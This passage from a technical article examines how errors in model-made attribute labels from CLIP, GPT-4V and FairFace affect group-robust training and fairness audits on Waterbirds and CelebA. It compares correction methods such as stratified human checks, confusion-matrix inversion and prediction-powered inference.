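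| Source of background labels | Precision of "waterbirds on land" | Accuracy an audit would report (truth: 60%) | Worst-group accuracy after training, hard labels | Worst-group accuracy after training, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 100% | 60% | 90.7% | not applicable |
| CLIP with prompts | 72% | 70% | 87.6% | 89.4% |
| Classifier, whole validation set | 63% | 73% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
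| Classifier, 5% of validation set | 36% | 83% | 87.5% | 89.2% |

In the bottom row, nearly two-thirds of the images in the smallest group don't belong there. An audit with these labels would overstate the group's accuracy by 23 points and might well miss the problem. Training with the same labels reached 87.5%, almost the same as training with CLIP's much more precise groups.

### Why training tolerates errors that mislead an audit

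Only 5% of the waterbirds in the training set are on land. If training gave the two waterbird groups equal total weight, waterbirds on land would carry 50% of the weight on waterbirds with perfect labels and about 37% with CLIP's labels. With the least precise labels in the table, they would carry about 18%, still more than three times their original share. Group DRO can raise their share further because it keeps increasing the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, instead of keeping the weights fixed.

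The wrongly included images do little harm in training, because an error in the background label leaves the class label correct. A waterbird on water that is mislabeled as a waterbird on land still trains the classifier to answer "waterbird". The only harm is that it takes up weight that could have gone to a rarer image. In an audit, the same image adds a correct answer to the wrong group and raises that group's reported accuracy.

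A method that needs the labels after training has no such protection. TIE uses a background label to correct the vector of every test image, so a wrong label leads to a wrong correction. This is why CLIP's labels could lower TIE's accuracy so much.

### A guarantee that overlooks rare groups

Setlur and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect good results. According to their Theorem 5.1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the worst-group error of a classifier trained on model-made groups is at most roughly

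$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(CK/\delta)}{n}}+\text{err}$$

Here $C$ measures how flexible the classifier is, $K$ is the number of groups, $n$ is the number of training images, and err is the annotator model's error rate on the attribute. The first term is the error that would remain with reference labels, so each percentage point of labelling error should add no more than about one point to the worst-group error. The proof also includes the lowest worst-group loss that training can reach, which the theorem leaves out.

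The proof starts by comparing a true group with the group that the annotator model creates. The two can differ because the annotator model misses some images and wrongly adds others. If the trained classifier's error rate on the model-made group is known, its error rate on the true group can exceed it by at most

$$(1-\text{recall})+(1-\text{precision})$$

The proof adds the share of a group's images that the annotator model misses to the share of images assigned to that group that don't belong there. It then replaces this sum with the model's average error over all images, which is wrong for a rare group. On the Waterbirds training set, CLIP mislabels about 3% of the backgrounds. But it misses 16% of the images of waterbirds on land, and 28% of the images it assigns to that group don't belong there, so the sum is 44 points.

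In an extreme case, an annotator model could label every waterbird "water" and make no other mistakes. Its average error would be only 1.2%, because waterbirds on land are so rare, and the theorem would imply almost no loss. But the group "waterbirds on land" would be empty, so group DRO could not protect it.

With recall and precision restored, the inequality is correct but very loose. It allows for 44 extra points of error, whereas the experiments showed two or three. It is this loose because it covers the worst case, in which the classifier fails on every image the annotator model missed and succeeds on every image the annotator wrongly added. This rarely happens in training. It is a greater concern in audits, because the same images may be difficult for both the annotator model and the audited model.

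### Where reference labels were still needed

All the training results on Waterbirds and CelebA depend on reference labels. Both papers used them to define the groups in the final test, which showed that the training worked. The chest X-rays had no such test, so the 68.55% reported for them is only as reliable as GPT-4V's labels.

Reference labels probably also influenced the choice of settings. Ghosal and Li list the group labels required by their CLIP version as "None", but they report selecting models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and don't say that CLIP labelled that set too. The choice matters because one setting, which increases the emphasis on small groups during training, changed their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 5.1 points, more than the 3.1 points they lost by replacing reference labels with CLIP's hard labels. Setlur and colleagues don't explain how they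 chose their settings.

Someone without reference labels could select a model by its worst-group accuracy on groups labelled by CLIP. But errors in CLIP's labels would affect each of these measurements, as they would in an audit. Even if the wrong labels did little harm during training, they could still lead that person to select the wrong model.

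## Checking and correcting the annotator with a human-labelled sample

The simplest way for an auditor to check CLIP's labels is to draw 200 images at random, ask people to label them, and count how often they agree with CLIP. If the audit set has the same make-up as the Waterbirds training set, they will agree on about 194 images, or 97%. But that figure is almost no guide to CLIP's accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land. About four of the six disagreements will concern landbirds on land, the largest group. The sample will contain only two or three waterbirds on land, and about two times in three it will include none of the nine that CLIP mislabels.

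### Sampling by class and model-made label

The same effort goes further with *stratified sampling*, in which the auditor sorts the images into four piles by class and CLIP label, then samples each pile separately. CLIP labels 65 waterbirds "land", few enough for people to check them all. They would find 18 with water backgrounds, giving a precision of 72% with no sampling error. The pile of landbirds that CLIP labels "water" has 257 images.

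Recall takes far more human labels to estimate. CLIP labels 1,048 waterbirds "water", and nine of them, about one in 116, are actually on land. A random sample of 200 from the 1,048 would contain none of the nine about 15% of the time, and the auditor would then estimate CLIP's recall at 100%. If the sample contained two, the auditor would estimate that CLIP missed about ten, a recall of 82%, but the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 96%.

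Sorting also reduces the number of images people must label to collect enough from a rare group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), an audit using US census data, excludes groups with fewer than 25 labelled test cases from its comparisons. People would have to label about 2,100 randomly drawn images to find 25 waterbirds on land, but only about 35 of the images that CLIP puts in that group. Even with 25 images, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) offers a method for deciding how many samples an audit needs, but leaves errors in group membership for future work.

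The time saved by checking only a sample matters most when labelling requires an expert. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, put the time needed to label one medical image at 2 to 15 minutes. At that rate, checking all 2,400 chest X-rays that GPT-4V labelled for Setlur and colleagues would take 80 to 600 hours, while checking a sample of 200 would take 7 to 50 hours.

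### Removing the wrong images or inverting the errors

Once people have checked the 65 images, the auditor can drop the 18 mislabelled ones and measure the classifier's accuracy on the other 47. This leaves out only the nine waterbirds on land that the annotator missed. If the classifier is right on 28 of the 47, its accuracy on all 56 waterbirds on land is between 50%, if it gets all nine wrong, and 66%, if it gets all nine right.

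A second method keeps CLIP's groups and corrects the measured accuracies. It needs a *confusion matrix* for each class, a table of how many images with each true background receive each label. From the matrix for waterbirds, the auditor calculates the two precisions, $q_1$ for land and $q_2$ for water. If labelling errors are independent of the classifier's mistakes within each true group, the measured accuracies $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are known mixtures of the true ones. Solving for the true accuracy on land gives

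$$A=\frac{q_2\hat A-(1-q_1)\hat B}{q_1+q_2-1}$$

With measured accuracies of 69.7% on land and 94.7% on water, and precisions of 0.723 and 0.991, this is

$$A=\frac{0.991\times69.7\%-0.277\times94.7\%}{0.714}\approx60\%$$

The correction removes the 10-point bias, but dividing by 0.714 raises the standard error from about 5.7 points to about 8.

The correction assumes independence, which is doubtful when both models receive the same image. The table again uses the simple model of correlated scores, in which whatever makes CLIP answer "water" also tends to make the classifier answer "waterbird". The true accuracy on land is 60% in every row.

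| Correlation between the scores | Uncorrected | Inverted confusion matrix | 18 wrong images removed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 53% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 44% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 49% | 31% | 53% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the estimate corrected with the inverted matrix is off by 16 points, while the uncorrected estimate is off by only 2. The matrix correction treats the 18 images that CLIP mislabels as typical waterbirds on water, which the classifier gets right 95% of the time. The classifier gets only about 68% of these 18 right, so the correction subtracts too many successes. Removing the mislabelled images by hand requires no assumption about them. The remaining error comes only from the nine missed images and stays within about 7 points.

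Borrowing CLIP's error rates from another dataset adds a further risk. The auditor must then also estimate how many waterbirds are really on land, and when that group is small, a slight error in the rates changes the estimate a lot. With the correct rates, an auditor who finds 65 waterbird images labelled "land" would estimate that 56 waterbirds are on land. If the borrowed error rate for water backgrounds were one percentage point too high, the estimate would fall to 43.

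### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining many model-made values with a few human ones. To estimate an average, they start with the model's average and subtract its average error on a sample that people have also labelled:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)$$

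Here $f$ is the model's value, $y_i$ is the human value, $N$ is the number of images without human labels and $n$ the number with them. The second term estimates the *rectifier*, the correction for the model's bias. A 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the model's errors and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ that of its values. Since $N$ is large, the width depends mainly on the errors. Accurate labels make the interval narrower than human labels alone would, and bad labels can make it wider, but in large samples it stays valid either way. The estimator itself is older: Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians know it as the difference estimator.

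The classifier's accuracy on waterbirds on land is the number it gets right divided by the total number in that group. The auditor can correct each of these two counts separately. In an invented example, people check all 65 images that CLIP places in the group and a random 200 of the other 1,048 waterbirds. Among the 200, they find two on land, one of which the classifier gets right. Each of the 200 represents 5.24 of the 1,048 images.

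| Step | Waterbirds on land | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's labels | 65 | 45 |
| Subtract the images that show water | −18 | −17 |
| Add the missed images (2 and 1, each times 5.24) | +10.5 | +5.2 |
| Corrected total | 57.5 | 33.2 |

The correction lowers the accuracy from 69% to 58%. It doesn't require CLIP's errors to be independent of the classifier's, because the auditor knows whether the classifier was right on every image that people checked. If CLIP and the classifier tend to fail on the same images, the sample reflects that.

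The example samples the two piles at different rates, but the basic formula assumes a simple random sample. The table compares the approximate standard errors of three designs, each with 265 human labels on waterbirds. The true accuracies are 60% on land and 95% on water, and errors are independent.

| Design | Standard error of accuracy on land |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels only | 12 points |
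| Random sample, prediction-powered | 7 points |
| All 65 labelled "land" and 200 of the rest, weighted | 5 points |

These figures describe accuracy on this set of 1,113 waterbirds. If the auditor uses them to estimate accuracy on other images, even perfect labels leave a standard error of 6.5 points, because the set has only 56 waterbirds on land.

Two conditions are easy to break: the images with human labels must come from the same collection as the rest, and the annotator model must be independent of the checked sample. A convenient set of sharp, well-centred photographs breaks the first. An auditor breaks the second by trying ten pairs of prompts on the sample, keeping the pair that agrees best with the human labels, and then estimating its errors on the same images. This will underestimate the errors, so the auditor needs a separate sample for choosing prompts. The interval formula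 is also unreliable when it is based on only one or two missed images, because it assumes roughly normal errors.

Gao and Gronsbell address the reverse problem in fairness audits, where everyone's group is known but the correct outcome, such as a diagnosis, is known only for a small sample. Within each group, they predict the missing outcomes from the audited model's score and other patient data, then average these predictions over the unlabelled cases. In audits of health records and medical images, this cut the variance by about half compared with using only the labelled cases, roughly what doubling the number of labels would achieve. Their guarantees require plenty of labelled cases in each group, and the gains don't carry over directly to audits where the group is missing.

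### Soft weights

Soft labels offer a correction without choosing a background for each image. If $p_i$ is the probability that waterbird $i$ is on land, and $c_i$ is 1 when the classifier gets it right and 0 otherwise, the weighted accuracy on land is

$$\hat A=\frac{\sum_i p_i c_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Ghosal and Li's training method, PG-DRO, applies the same weights to the classifier's losses. They judge the weights by how robust the trained classifier is and report no test of *calibration*, that is, whether about 80% of the images given an 80% probability of land actually show land.

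A human-labelled sample can test whether CLIP's probabilities are calibrated, but each class has to be tested separately. When CLIP assigns 50% each to land and water, the chance that the background is land is about 23% if the bird is a waterbird and 86% if it is a landbird. These estimates use the error rates and group sizes of the Waterbirds training set and assume normally distributed scores. Adjusting the temperature can't correct this difference because it leaves a 50% probability unchanged.

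Even with perfect calibration, the weighted accuracy is right only if the classifier does equally well on land and water among images with the same probability. This condition fails under the same assumptions, with true accuracies of 60% and 95% and independent errors, and the weighted accuracy on land comes to about 70%, the same as with hard labels. Checking the condition would take many human-labelled images in each narrow band of probability.

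### Leaving uncertain images out

An auditor can also leave an image unlabelled when its score is close to the point where CLIP's label switches from land to water. In the same model of CLIP's scores, discarding every image within one standard deviation of that point removes 18% of all images, but the share varies greatly between groups.

| Group | Share discarded |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 48% |
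| Landbirds on water | 40% |
| Landbirds on land | 18% |
| Waterbirds on water | 13% |

The precision of "waterbirds on land" rises from 72% to about 97%, but only about 28 of the 56 images are left, the ones with the clearest backgrounds.

It would be better to have people label the discarded images, which include about 165 waterbirds. If people labelled those and the auditor kept CLIP's labels for the rest, the group would be missing only about one image and contain about one wrong one. This assumes that CLIP's mistakes lie close to the switching point. CLIP could be confidently wrong about a gull that strongly suggests water, so people should also check a random sample of the confident labels.

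### Agreement among several models

Running several models and trusting the labels on which they agree would be cheaper than hiring people. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, compared three models that label faces: FairFace (a classifier trained on the dataset of that name), CLIP and DeepFace. To get faces whose race and gender were known, they used two image generators, FLUX.1-Dev and SD3.5-Large, to produce groups of two to four people of the same race and gender, such as "three Black women". They kept the images in which a detector found the right number of faces, which left 1,832 faces.

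| Model | Race: accuracy | Race: no usable answer | Gender: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 2.5% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 7.5% | 92.7% |

The test used only four race categories: White, Black, Asian and Indian. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön dropped "Middle Eastern" and "Latino/Hispanic" because earlier studies found that models often confuse them with other categories. The accuracies are therefore for an easier task than labelling a real crowd. "No usable answer" means that a model chose one of the dropped categories, which CLIP never did because its prompts didn't offer them.

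The reference label is also only the prompt given to the generator. A generator prompted for a Black woman may draw someone who looks more typical of that description than real people often do. CLIP is not independent of the generators either, since both use CLIP text encoders to interpret the prompt. If CLIP associates a word with a certain look, the generator may draw that look and CLIP may then recognise it.

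The three models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 for both race and gender (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The calculation probably left out some of the 1,832 faces, because the accuracies in the table would limit alpha for gender to about 0.90 over all of them. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön call the models' agreement an "independent check" on FairFace's accuracy.

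Agreement between models is strong evidence that a label is correct only if the models tend to err on different images. Suppose three models each label a two-valued attribute correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 73% of images and are wrong on about one in 730 of those. If they all fail on the same images, they agree on every image but are wrong on 10% of them, so a higher agreement rate does not mean that the agreed labels are more accurate.

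Models that learned from similar images and captions are likely to make the same errors. If several models trained on web data all associate gulls with water, they may all label the forest behind a gull "water". When models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so people know which images to check. But checking only the disagreements, as Hong and colleagues did, misses the errors that the models share.

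People may share the models' difficulties. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used the FairFace classifier to label 56,000 faces from eight image generators. They also asked 19 people to identify race from faces. These raters correctly identified 89% to 97% of White, Black and Asian faces, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. FairFace also had trouble with Latino and Indian faces, so Wei and colleagues merged the three categories into "Others". They argue that the problem comes from judging these categories by appearance, not from this particular classifier. Merging them makes the labels more reliable, but hides any failure that affects only one of the three.

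Wei and colleagues also tested FairFace under the conditions they wanted to compare. Their audit measures how the demographics of generated faces change when the prompt specifies an emotion, so a classifier that mistook angry women for men could have produced a false result. They checked FairFace's labels for 4,000 faces per emotion against the prompts. Under every emotion, FairFace correctly identified at least 97% of each gender and confused Asian and White faces at most 2% of the time. The prompts again served as ground truth, but testing each emotion separately can reveal errors that vary with emotion, which overall accuracy would hide.

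### When people check a model's proposals

A model can also propose spurious attributes for people to accept or reject. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, used this approach to build a test set of questions about images. They started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 11,225 of them wrongly and then checked those errors for signs of a spurious correlation, such as answering "rainy" because someone in a sunny scene carries an umbrella.

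| Stage | Questions remaining |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's wrong answers | 11,225 |
| Attributed to a spurious correlation by GPT-4o | 1,717 |
| Accepted by people | 194 |
| Passed a test with generated images | 124 |

People rejected 89% of GPT-4o's proposed explanations, which would otherwise have gone into the test set. One reason may be that GPT-4o was told in the published prompt that the error is "most likely due to spurious correlation" and was asked for two attributes that could explain it.

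People checked for spurious correlations only in the 1,717 questions that GPT-4o had accepted, not in the 9,508 it had passed over, so the check measures the precision of its proposals but not their recall. The annotation tool also showed reviewers GPT-4o's suggested attributes, which could have influenced them, although they rejected most of the suggestions.

In the last stage, Yang and colleagues tested the explanations by generating ten images with the suspected attribute and ten without it for each question. People checked that the images matched their descriptions. A question passed if the attribute lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more, a difference of three answers out of ten. A model that gets half of the images right regardless of the attribute would show such a drop by chance about 13% of the time, and at least one of three such models would do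 so about a third of the time. Since 64% of the questions passed, chance can't explain most of the results, but some of the 124 attributes may have no effect.

### Errors in the human labels

In practice, a few people usually do the final check. Two members of the research team did the annotation for SpuriVerse, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other annotators might have judged differently. Lafargue and colleagues had three non-experts label 10,000 generated faces and 1,500 CelebA pictures, and decided the gender labels by majority vote. The annotators rarely agreed fully on two neighbouring skin types, III and IV, so the researchers merged the two types.

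A majority vote produces a single answer even when the picture supports two. If two of three people label a lakeshore "land", the final label does not show that one person saw water. In Waterbirds, people might not reject the same 18 images as a comparison with the reference labels does, because those labels record the category of the source photograph. For hair colour in CelebA, two careful annotators disagreed on about one face in ten. Keeping the individual votes, or allowing "both" and "cannot tell", would let the auditor report how much the group's accuracy depends on the doubtful images.

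Even rare human mistakes can distort an estimate of recall. CLIP labels 1,048 waterbird images "water", and nine of them actually show land. If people mistake water for land in just 1% of images, they will wrongly label about ten more of these as land, and CLIP's recall will appear to be about 71% instead of 84%. A second person should therefore recheck all of the roughly 20 images in this group that the first person labels "land", without seeing the first person's answer or CLIP's.
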